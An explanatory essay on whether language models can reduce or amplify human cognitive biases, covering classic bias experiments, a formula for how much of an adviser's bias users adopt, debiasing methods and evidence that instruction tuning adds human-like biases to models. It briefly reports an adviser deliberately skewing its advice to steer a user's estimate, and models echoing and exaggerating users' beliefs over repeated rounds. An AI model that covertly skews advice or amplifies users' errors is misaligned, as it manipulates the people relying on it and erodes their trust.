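# Can Language Models Reduce Human Cognitive Bias When They Are Biased Themselves?

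## What cognitive bias is and how an adviser can change it

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard, such as the rules of probability or the principle that irrelevant wording should not change a choice. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the subject its modern form in the 1970s. People judge uncertain things using a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that these heuristics are mostly useful but lead to errors in predictable directions. They did not attribute the errors to wishful thinking, since several persisted even when the experimenters paid for correct answers. Trained researchers also made the same mistakes when they judged by intuition.

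Many people now ask a language model for a second opinion on such judgments, whether about a forecast, a diagnosis or a job applicant. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers first train it on a vast body of mostly human writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it on human ratings to make it more likely to give the kind of answers raters prefer. A reasoning model has extra training in writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Both the writing and the ratings can pass on human biases, and researchers have found some of the classic ones in models. A model may therefore need the same correction as the person it advises.

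### Bias, noise and ignorance

A wrong judgment need not be a biased one. Suppose several judges sentence people for the same crime. If one gives a month, another a year and another seven years, the sentences are noisy: they scatter. If the sentences agree closely but all run too long, they are biased. In an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman defined bias as the average of the errors and noise as their variability, and gave the equation that joins them:

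mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Three estimates that miss by 10, 20 and 30 points in the same direction have a bias of 20 points. Their mean squared error is about 467, of which 400 comes from the bias and 67 from the scatter.

Ignorance is different from bias. A forecaster who knows only that someone will toss a fair coin twice should put the chance of two heads at 25%. That forecast looks poor when two heads come up, but it is the right one given what the forecaster knows. Only more information, such as the result of the first toss, could improve it.

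Kahneman also uses "bias" for the mental mechanism that produces an error. The statistical sense is safer for machines, because a model whose estimates are too high on average is biased in that sense, whatever mechanism produces them.

### How a classic task measures bias

A single answer seldom reveals a bias, because the person who gave it may be biased, careless or badly informed. In a classic bias task, psychologists therefore give two groups the same problem with one irrelevant feature changed. If they assign people to the groups at random, knowledge and random variation in answers should be about equal in both, so any sizeable difference between the groups' answers comes from the irrelevant feature.

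Anchoring is a cognitive bias in which a number seen beforehand pulls an estimate towards it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked for an estimate of the percentage. The group that saw 10 gave a median of 25, and the group that saw 65 gave a median of 45. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The 20-point gap shows that an irrelevant number influenced at least one group, though not which, so the experimenters could detect the bias without knowing the correct answer.

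A framing effect is a change of choice when the same outcomes are described differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain option. Saving 200 out of 600 people means losing 400, so the wording alone changed the share choosing the certain option by 50 percentage points. Physicians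 and university faculty showed the same reversal.

The wheel-of-fortune question is a belief task, which means it has a factually correct answer. An adviser can help with it simply by knowing that answer. The disease problem is a preference task, in which neither programme is the right one. Psychologists can score only whether a person's choices are consistent, so an adviser can help only by getting the person to choose the same way under both descriptions.

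Other tasks change a feature that should affect people's answers, and they reveal a bias when the answers change too little or not at all. In the 1974 article, one group learned that a set of personality sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another group learned that it came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the first group. The two groups gave essentially the same probabilities. This is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is in general.

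Debiasing is any method meant to make a judgment less biased, whether it changes the person, the procedure or the way the problem is presented. Sometimes changing the presentation is enough. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen by 73% of them. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together are better, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When 86 other people were shown the combined options, all of them chose the better pair. Tversky and Kahneman thought that in practical matters such as choosing investments, people could not combine their options this way "without computational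 aids".

### A simple model of advice

Psychologists usually study advice in three steps: a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise. The weight on advice, w, is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the person moves:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give the example of someone who starts at 150, hears 163 and settles on 155. That person has moved 5 points out of 13, a weight of 0.38. Rearranged, the formula makes the final estimate (1 − w) times the person's own plus w times the adviser's. Subtract the true value from every estimate, average over many people, and the same relation holds for bias:

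b_final = (1 − w) · b_person + w · b_model

If people overestimate by 20 points and give the model a weight of 0.5, their aided judgment (the one they make with the model's help) depends on the model's own bias as follows.

| Person's bias | Model's bias | Bias of the aided judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +10 | +15 | Reduction |
| +20 | +20 | +20 | Pass-through |
| +20 | +30 | +25 | Amplification |
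| +20 | −20 | 0 | Reduction (complete) |
| 0 | +20 | +10 | Imported bias |

Reduction means the aided judgment is less biased than the unaided one, pass-through means it is about equally biased, and amplification means it is more biased. Imported bias is bias that comes from the model and was absent from the unaided judgment.

A biased adviser can therefore help, sometimes more than an unbiased one. A model with no bias would leave 10 points of error, while the model that underestimates by 20 leaves none. If the person gives their own estimate and the model's equal weight, any model bias between −60 and +20 reduces the error. This range narrows as the person trusts the model more, and it is only −20 to +20 for someone who adopts the model's answer outright.

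An adviser could in principle use this deliberately. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) derives the recommendation that moves a person's final estimate to a chosen target. When the person weights the advice and their own estimate equally and has no other adviser, this is the −20 case in the table, where the adviser's error is as large as the person's but in the opposite direction. In the paper's experiment, 69 people made forecasts about municipal tasks, some with advice deliberately shifted to offset the known error of a second adviser, an AI. The shifted advice reduced the average final error but did not eliminate it, probably in part because people gave their own first judgment about a third of the weight, while the policy assumed they would give it none. The method looks fragile outside a laboratory, because the adviser has to know the other error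 in advance and a person who learns that the advice was shifted has good reason to stop trusting it.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found that they gave advice an average weight of 0.39, though publication bias may have inflated this somewhat. At that weight, even an unbiased model would leave about 12 of the 20 points. The weight was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. No other factor in the main analysis had an independent effect, but the analysis left out the advice's actual accuracy, which was known for too few of the results. A model's reputation may therefore determine how much of its bias people adopt.

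In a study by Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 89 people judged the proportions of two colours in a display, saw a program's recommendation and answered again. A simple averaging model fitted their behaviour best. But an average weight doesn't show whether people compromise on each judgment. Someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. If that choice is unrelated to the size of the errors, the formula still gives the right average bias, but not the bias of any single judgment, because most judgments keep the person's bias in full and the rest take on the model's.

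The problem is more serious when the weight a person gives advice depends on the advice itself. Love and colleagues review earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether people trust advice more or less when it is far from their own estimate. If they trust it less, a model meant to correct their bias is at a disadvantage, because correcting people requires disagreeing with them.

The model's bias may not be a fixed number either. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, a 2026 paper on charitable giving, reports that a model asked directly about a £97 donation gave the full sum to charity 20 times out of 20. Yet people who discussed their decision with the model donated no differently from people who had no advice. The paper suggests that a model's answers in isolation may not carry over into conversation. People would also donate the same amounts if they gave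 the advice almost no weight, so the result does not show which term of the formula was responsible. In either case, a bias score for the model alone cannot predict its effect on users, even if its advice does not shift with what they say.

### Why better accuracy does not prove less bias

An aid that only adds information can make people more accurate without changing their bias. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with forecasters who predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. The last column below gives each forecaster's Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over many rounds. Lower scores are better.

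| Forecaster | Forecast of two heads | Average forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the coin is fair | always 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Knows the coin is fair and sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| Thinks heads has a 60% chance | always 36% | 36% | 0.200 |
| Thinks heads has a 60% chance and sees the first toss | 0% or 60% | 30% | 0.130 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.250 |

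Seeing the first toss improves the score of the forecaster who overrates heads from 0.200 to 0.130, which is better than the score of an unbiased forecaster who hasn't seen it. The forecaster's belief about the coin is still just as wrong. The average forecast moves closer to 25% only because there is one fewer toss to predict. A language model that supplies a missing fact may likewise improve its user's forecasts without correcting the user's bias.

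Averaging a person's estimates with a model's can also raise accuracy by cancelling scatter. Suppose each overestimates by 20 points on average, and their estimates scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 20. The person alone has a mean squared error of 400 from bias plus 400 from scatter, or 800. If the two scatter independently, averaging their estimates halves the scatter term and lowers the total to 600, a quarter less, while the bias is unchanged. The gain is smaller if the two tend to err on the same cases. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, where simple averaging of geopolitical forecasts worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

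Training designed to reduce bias can improve forecasts mainly by reducing noise. In a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, the organisers randomly assigned some participants to a tutorial that warned against overconfidence, base-rate neglect and other biases. Satopää and colleagues compared trained and untrained individuals on 191 questions, 30 days before each was settled. The trained group had the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.21, but this score does not distinguish between kinds of error. In the researchers' statistical model, bias was 0.45 with training and 0.46 without, information was 0.34 in both groups, and noise was 0.70 with training and 0.91 without. Nearly all the gain therefore came from less noise. The model defines bias as a tendency to overrate the chance that the status quo will change, and it counts overconfidence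 as noise, so the tutorial may well have reduced a bias that psychologists would recognise.

Researchers have to test people with and without the adviser on a task that measures the bias to find out whether the adviser reduces it. If the estimates of groups shown different anchors differ by 20 points without the adviser and by 8 points with it, the adviser has reduced anchoring, whether or not accuracy improved.

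There are three views on what such tests will show for language models. One is that models can correct their users, because they can supply methods and outside information that counter a bias even when their own judgments are flawed. Another is that models repeat and amplify their users' biases, because they learned from human writing and human approval. A third is that the result depends on the model's role, so the same model might reduce a bias when it questions a person's reasoning but add to it when it gives a verdict.

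## The case that models can supply the methods that reduce bias in people

Psychologists have found several methods that reduce bias in people, but most people don't have one ready when they make a decision. Training takes time, and its effects may fade. Someone who has learned to look for reasons against a first guess may forget to do so under pressure. A language model is available when someone is deciding, and it can adapt a general method to their problem. Optimists think a model can make people's judgments less biased in this way.

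This argument does not require an unbiased model. In the formula for advice, the model's bias reaches the user only through the model's estimate, so a model that gives no estimate and only asks the user for reasons against their first answer passes on no bias this way. If the question works, it also reduces the user's own bias. For example, if it lowers a user's overestimate from 20 points to 12, the error is 12 points even if the model's own estimate would have been 30 points too high. The model's bias can still affect its choice of questions and warnings, but these probably influence the user less than a number they might adopt.

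*Design Sketches* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, is a detailed proposal for AI tools meant to help people make decisions they would later endorse. One is a coach that mostly listens, asks questions and pushes back where that might help. Another, a "guardian angel", would run alongside a person's email and documents and flag actions they might regret. The proposal belongs to a series, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. The Future of Life Foundation has funded similar work through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which offered people $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks developing such tools.

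The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related case for "Choice Engines", AI tools that help consumers choose. Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026) argues that they could help people overcome biases that harm their future selves while leaving them free to choose. Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies could use the same tools to exploit people's biases (*Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, 2024) and that the tools may show biases of their own (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

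These are arguments and designs, not test results. The evidence behind them comes from research on reducing bias without a language model, and it is much stronger for some methods than for others.

### Warnings

A warning alerts people to a bias while they are making a judgment, without training them to avoid it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments and found that warnings are usually specific to one kind of decision. In one experiment, people made better restocking decisions when they were warned about the bullwhip effect, in which a company's orders for stock swing more widely than its customers' demand.

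General knowledge about biases helps much less. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, cite several earlier studies in which teaching people that biases exist was not enough to reduce them. One likely reason is that people look for bias by examining their own thoughts and feelings. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues explain in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025) that a person can notice that nuclear power feels unsafe but cannot observe the mental process that produced the feeling. Someone warned about bias may therefore look for it, find none and change nothing. People also tend to think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot.

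A warning may also leave people unsure how far to correct, or even in which direction. For example, confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, can make an analyst's estimate of a risk too high or too low, depending on what the analyst first believed.

A model could easily give specific warnings, and they would lose little compared with printed ones. If a user asks whether £400,000 is too much for a house, the model can point out that the asking price may pull their estimate towards it, and suggest they look at recent sales before considering the price again.

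The difficulty is knowing when to warn the user. Suppose an assistant monitors 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are seriously biased. If it catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it gives 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones. About 70% of its warnings are false, so users may learn to ignore them all. Forethought accepts that people would tolerate a guardian angel only if it were highly reliable. A model that gives warnings only when consulted avoids most of the false alarms, but it misses biased decisions that nobody asks it about.

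### Practice with feedback

The most thoroughly studied training lets people make a biased judgment, shows them the error and has them try again. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared this with watching a video. In the first experiment, some people played a detective game about a missing neighbour, with decisions designed to bring out three biases: the bias blind spot, confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character when the situation explains it better. After each of three levels, players saw how biased their choices had been, learned strategies for avoiding the errors and did practice problems. The others watched a 30-minute video that explained the same biases and strategies. A second experiment used a new game and video to cover three more biases: anchoring, judging probability by resemblance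 to a type, and assuming that other people share one's feelings and values.

The researchers randomly assigned people to the game or the video and tested them before training, immediately afterwards, and 8 or 12 weeks later. 481 people finished the laboratory sessions, and 388 took the later test. Their bias scores fell as follows.

| Training | Reduction immediately after | Reduction 8 or 12 weeks later |
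|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

The first experiment also suggests that knowing about a bias does little to reduce it. On a 100-point test of recognising the three biases, the average score rose from 35 to 69 among people who watched the video, but only from 36 to 59 among those who played the game. Yet the players' own judgments improved more. Feedback may not fully explain their advantage, because the games lasted about twice as long as the videos and taught extra rules of logic and statistics. For anchoring, the game and the video worked equally well, though the anchoring test was not very reliable.

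Neither experiment had an untrained group. Some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test a second time, so the reductions in the table are probably upper estimates of the training's effect. The comparison between game and video does not have this problem, because both groups took the same tests.

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, give a more cautious estimate. They found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants, and 41 of the trials contributed to the main comparison between trained and untrained students. The pooled effect was g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

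The statistic g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, with a small correction for sample size. If scores on a 100-point bias test have a standard deviation of 20, then g = 0.26 is a difference of about 5 points. If scores are bell-shaped and half of untrained students would make a certain error, about 40% of trained students would make it. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 44% and 35%.

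Even this modest figure may be too high. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias, which here means weaknesses in design or reporting that could distort the results. Swaryandini and colleagues also saw some risk that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Most of the evidence came from tasks like those the students had trained on, so we can infer little from it about their decisions outside the classroom.

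In the essay *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the same team reports that games did better than lectures and that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, but that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge". That seems to conflict with Morewedge and colleagues, whose first game reduced confirmation bias substantially. The missing untrained group may explain part of the difference. The results may also differ partly because "confirmation bias" covers several tasks, some of which are probably easier to teach than others.

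### From the training room to a real decision

Training has practical value only if people use it when nobody reminds them. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this with graduate business students in Paris in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*. The students played the detective game and also worked on a business case about a racing team in a separate course with different teachers. Nobody told them the two were connected.

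The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The student must choose whether to race despite a possible engine failure. The story and the potential winnings favour racing. One graph shows engine failures at different temperatures, which seems inconclusive on its own. The student has to compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold. A student who looks only for support for racing will probably stop before making that comparison.

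Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. That is a reduction of 13 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. The journal's abstract, published as *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, also gives 19%, but the abstract of the accepted manuscript gives 29%.

The students chose their own training sessions, so the comparison was not randomised. More careful students might have signed up for earlier dates, and the trained group did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for that score, grades and work experience. Among the 50 students who trained within a day before or after the case, 50% of those already trained chose to race, compared with 86% of those not yet trained. These checks make it likely that the training helped, though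 the size of the effect is uncertain.

Heerma van Voss and colleagues tried a shorter session with 118 master's students and 71 analysts who assess national risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government. The analysts made up more than half of all those doing this work in the country. In about 40 minutes, both groups heard an explanation of biases and worked through the racing case. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students from the start, and both groups showed less after the session. Even so, the analysts' average stayed above 0.35 on a scale where 1 means every answer showed the bias. Everyone received the training and took the second test in the same session, so the improvement may come partly or entirely from repeated testing, and it is unclear how long it lasts.

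In their 2021 review, Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that tested people at least two weeks after training, or tested them secretly in a realistic setting unlike the training. They found 12 that measured lasting effects, only one of which also measured transfer to a realistic setting. Eleven of the 12 used games or videos, often on the same few biases. Most found that the benefit of games lasted, but the reviewers concluded that there was not yet enough evidence that training substantially improves real-life decisions.

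Doubt about whether training transfers to real situations is also the best argument for using a model. Sellier and colleagues describe a view, which they attribute partly to Kahneman, that trained people can correct a bias when something prompts them but that real situations contain no such prompts. If that is right, a model could provide the prompts, though it would have less to add if training transfers well without them. The Paris result is consistent with both possibilities, since training seems to have helped without any reminder, yet more than half of the trained students still chose to race.

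A model could also provide the training. It can write new practice problems, mark them at once and explain each error, at far less cost than producing a video game. It is less able to provide feedback on real outcomes. As Morewedge and colleagues note, weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain (it rains on about 70% of the days to which they give a 70% chance) but overconfident about general knowledge. They forecast rain often and soon learn whether it fell. An employer who rejects an applicant never learns how that person would have done in the job. If a model gives its own assessment of the decision in place of the missing outcome, the user may learn the model's biases along with its good advice.

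Feedback on how people make decisions can partly reduce their bias. Fasolo and colleagues describe an experiment in which investors learned whether their trades matched those of unbiased or successful investors. The feedback reduced their tendency to sell rising shares too early and hold falling ones too long. If users keep a record of their past decisions and let a model read it, the model could make similar comparisons and score their forecasts once the outcomes are known.

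### Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite means asking why a first judgment might be wrong. It works by bringing to mind evidence that the first impression pushed aside. After anchoring on a high price, for example, people tend to think of reasons why the price might be fair, and the exercise makes them think of reasons why it might not be. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) suggests that it also makes people less certain and less inclined to trust an outcome just because they can easily imagine it.

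Fasolo and colleagues cite an experiment in which considering the opposite corrected anchoring in evaluations of employees. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports a weaker effect on ratings of suppliers. Among people who had seen a high anchor, those who considered the opposite gave the supplier an average of 5.75 for cost, compared with 6.21 for those who did not. They also put their likelihood of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74%. Both differences are about a third of a standard deviation and are significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the effect can go in only one direction. Ratings of service did not change significantly.

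One experiment reported that students became less overconfident, and better at predicting when they would finish their work, after considering the opposite by listing reasons why they might do badly in a coming exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* and found neither effect. Considering the opposite therefore seems to help modestly with some judgments, but researchers cannot yet predict its effect well.

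A model can easily supply this method because it can list objections to almost any claim within seconds. The list may also include objections the user would not think of. But in the usual form of the exercise, people think of the reasons themselves, and that effort may be part of what changes their minds. A user can skim a model's list, find it unconvincing and keep the original estimate. The objections may also be the wrong ones if the model does not account for what is unusual about the case.

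A model can reduce this loss by asking before it answers. *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making* (2025) recommends a similar division of work, with people as judges and the AI as "provocateur", on the grounds that such decisions depend on knowledge and values that only the user has. A model might first ask for two reasons why the estimate could be too high and add its own only after the user replies. This takes the user longer, and some people will stop answering.

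### Imagining that a plan has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. In the version the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, each member first writes down reasons alone, including any that would normally seem impolite. The members then take turns reading them out, and the project manager uses the list to improve the plan. Treating the failure as a fact seems to make reasons easier to think of. The exercise also gives people permission to criticise a plan their colleagues support.

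In *The premortem*, Collins calls the research on premortems thin and corrects Klein's popular claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The figure comes from a 1989 study in which people listed about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not check whether those reasons were any good.

Collins reviews later experiments that are more informative. In one, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an influenza outbreak. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. In another, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges found that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both original and plausible than the teams that brainstormed.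 The premortem teams also identified more of the unexpected problems that had arisen in the real project on which the exercise was based.

Lower confidence is an improvement only when people are overconfident, and it may not change what they do. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also made them more likely to blame the imagined failure on things they couldn't control, such as bad luck, and they did no more to improve their results. These people worked alone on personal goals, so the findings may not apply to teams planning a project.

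A model can run the exercise and suggest causes of failure drawn from many similar projects. To address the problem that Gandhi found, it could also ask users which of the causes they could prevent and what they will do about each. These studies don't show whether that would work.

A model cannot supply information that only the team has unless someone gives it that information. In one of Klein's examples, a man who had said nothing in earlier meetings revealed during the premortem that the project's software would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. A model might help by collecting concerns anonymously before the meeting, but a manager who runs a premortem alone with a model loses much of the method's value.

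A related method is to plan backwards, starting from the finished task and working towards the present. In four experiments reported in *Backward planning*, people who did this predicted later completion times than people who planned forwards, which counters the usual tendency to expect to finish too soon. A model can easily guide a user through the steps, though the prediction still depends on how well they know the task.

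### Changing how a problem is displayed

Presenting information differently can make the right answer easy to see. Morewedge and colleagues give the example that improving a car from 16 to 20 miles per gallon saves more fuel than improving one from 34 to 50, though many people think the reverse. Over 10,000 miles, the first change saves 125 gallons (from 625 to 500) and the second saves 94 (from 294 to 200). People are better at recognising this when they see consumption as gallons per 100 miles, because they can simply subtract.

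When information is presented in a clearer form, a person doesn't need to learn about a bias, notice it or make an effort to resist it. This was also true when Tversky and Kahneman combined the gambles for people. Expertise is a poor substitute for clearer presentation, since physicians, like patients, change their preferences depending on whether the same treatment results are given as survival rates or death rates. Simple pictures of risk help both novices and trained experts.

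Fasolo and colleagues distinguish these changes to the decision's surroundings, which they call choice architecture, from methods that change how the person thinks. Of the 100 experiments they reviewed, 62 tested choice architecture, 32 tested training, warnings or feedback, and 6 combined the two approaches. About a third of the choice architecture experiments took place in the field, compared with 5 of the 32 that tested training, warnings or feedback. No experiment compared the two approaches, so the review cannot show which works better.

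This method probably suits language models best. A model can convert units, combine separate choices into one, or describe a medical treatment by both its survival rate and its death rate. Users can check many of these conversions instead of relying on the model's judgment. A model can also tailor the display to one person's decision, whereas a designer of forms or labels has to choose one display for everybody.

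Someone still has to decide which display is fair. Two accurate descriptions of a treatment can lead to different choices, and a model that shows only one pushes the user towards an answer without saying anything false. Sunstein's concern about self-interested companies applies here. Showing both descriptions is safer, but it may leave the user with two conflicting preferences and no rule for choosing between them. A better display may also have little carryover (an effect that remains when the person later judges without the aid), because the person has not had to learn anything.

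### Checklists

A checklist sets out in advance what a person should examine before reaching a conclusion. It prevents omissions and can keep a first impression from determining which facts seem important. Without one, an interviewer who likes an applicant may treat experience as essential if the applicant has it and as optional if not. In an interview for the Alliance for Decision Education's *Deciding, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman also stressed the value of judging the separate parts of a question before the whole.

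Axt and To cite a hiring experiment in which people who committed to their criteria before seeing the candidates showed no gender bias. Older evidence suggests that very simple formulas predict better than trained professionals in parole decisions, staff evaluations and psychological testing. Such a formula resembles a checklist that adds up the answers. Both findings support checklists only indirectly. The hiring experiment tested commitment to criteria rather than the use of a checklist. The formulas replaced the human verdict, whereas a person with a checklist can tick every box and still follow a first impression.

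A model can draft a checklist for an unfamiliar decision, present the questions in order and flag any the user skips. *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making* introduces InDecision, a tool of this kind that helps people develop and revise their criteria for a decision. But users may accept a checklist without thinking about it. A model's draft will reflect what people commonly write about such decisions, so a hiring checklist might include "cultural fit", a vague criterion that leaves room for the prejudice the checklist should prevent. The draft may also omit something that matters only in that workplace. Users keep more of the benefit if they write their own criteria first and then ask the model what is missing.

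### Getting people to use a method

Offering people a method reduces their bias only if they use it. If answering a question seriously cuts a user's bias by 20 points but only 30% of users do so, the average reduction is 6 points. It will be even smaller if those users were the least biased to begin with.

There is good reason to expect that few people will use debiasing methods. Heerma van Voss and colleagues report that few risk analysts have adopted them, although assessing risk is their profession. They suggest that the bias blind spot may be partly responsible, because people who think their own judgments are unbiased see no need for help. In their experiment, they detected no relation between how unbiased people thought they were and how much confirmation bias they showed. A model that waits for users to ask for help with bias will therefore not reliably reach those who need it most.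 Forethought likewise acknowledges that people with fixed beliefs may gain the most from its proposed coach and be the least willing to try it.

Supporters of these tools can reply that people already ask chatbots for advice, so nobody has to persuade them to adopt a separate debiasing programme. A model can include the method in its answer. Changes to how information is displayed are the easiest to include, because the user only has to read the answer. Considering the opposite and premortems are harder, because a user who asked for an estimate has to accept a question instead, and one in a hurry can tell the model to skip it.

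Organisations can get more people to use a method by making it the default. In an experiment that Morewedge and colleagues describe, university employees were 36% more likely to get a flu vaccination when the email gave them an appointment they could cancel than when it gave them a link to book one. An employer could likewise set up a model to prompt buyers for counterarguments before every large purchase unless they opt out. More buyers would see the prompt, but some would type anything to get past it. A fair trial of the tool has to count the decisions of everyone who was offered it, including those who ignored the prompt.

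## The case that models return and enlarge their users' biases

The methods above work only if the model makes users question a first answer or shows them the problem fairly. Pessimists expect ordinary models to do neither, because these models learned from human writing and approval. A model can also change the tone of the information it passes on. Because people consult models repeatedly, even a small biasing effect could grow.

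### When the advice depends on the user

The formula for advice treated the model's bias as fixed, but in a conversation it may depend on what the user has already said. Suppose the model's bias is s times the user's. The formula then becomes:

b_final = (1 − w) · b_person + w · s · b_person = b_person · [1 + w(s − 1)]

If s is below 1, the model has the same bias as the user but less of it, so its advice reduces the user's bias. When the user gives the advice a weight of 0.5 and s is 0.8, a bias of 20 points falls to 18. If s is 1, the user's bias stays the same, however much the user trusts the model. When s is 1.2, the 20-point bias rises to 22, and then to 24.2 if the user brings the new judgment back for a second round. After ten rounds it would be about 52, compared with about 7 if s were 0.8.

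Agreement alone cannot raise s above 1, because a model that repeats the user's estimate has an s of exactly 1. The model has to go further than the user in the same direction. It might do so because it adds new arguments for what the user already believes, because it has the same bias more strongly, or because it learned from many people's judgments and exaggerated their shared error. Growth over several rounds also requires users to treat each answer as their new starting point. Someone who returns to their original estimate every time stays at 22.

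A model can also have a fixed bias, c, that does not depend on the user, so its total bias is c + s · b_person. If c is 10 points, s is 0.8 and w is 0.5, a user who starts with no bias moves to 5 points after one round and 9.5 after two. Over many rounds, the user's bias approaches c / (1 − s), or 50 points. If the user's opinion had no effect on the model (s = 0), the limit would be only 10. Strong agreement with the user can therefore make a modest fixed bias more harmful, even when s is below 1.

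### Biases that models acquire in training

After pretraining a model on text, developers usually train it on examples of requests with good answers (instruction tuning) before any training on human ratings. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after these later stages.

One of the biases they tested was the certainty effect. People tend to choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000, and the 20% chance is worth more on average ($800 against $750). But they tend to choose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is again worth more ($3,200 against $3,000). Another was belief bias, judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. All diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, but it does not follow that some diamonds are transparent. Many people accept the argument because they know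 the conclusion is true.

The scores below run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a positive score means bias in the same direction as humans. The certainty effect score is how much the share of answers choosing the smaller prize rises when that prize becomes certain. The belief bias score is how much more often the model was right when common knowledge pointed to the correct answer than when the argument used invented words.

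| Model family | Training | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Pretraining only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3 | Plus instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3 | Plus human ratings | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | Pretraining only | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5 | Plus instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral | Pretraining only | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
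| Mistral | Plus instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score rose with instruction tuning, and GPT-3's scores rose again with training on human ratings. Results were mixed for a third bias, the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar one look better.

However, the pretrained models may have been poor at reasoning. A model that can barely do the task answers both versions of a question in much the same way, so its bias score is near zero. Some of the increase in bias may therefore be a side effect of learning to do the task. The researchers also measured the two kinds of model differently. They usually read a tuned model's choice from the text it wrote, but for a pretrained model they checked which of several possible answers it rated most likely.

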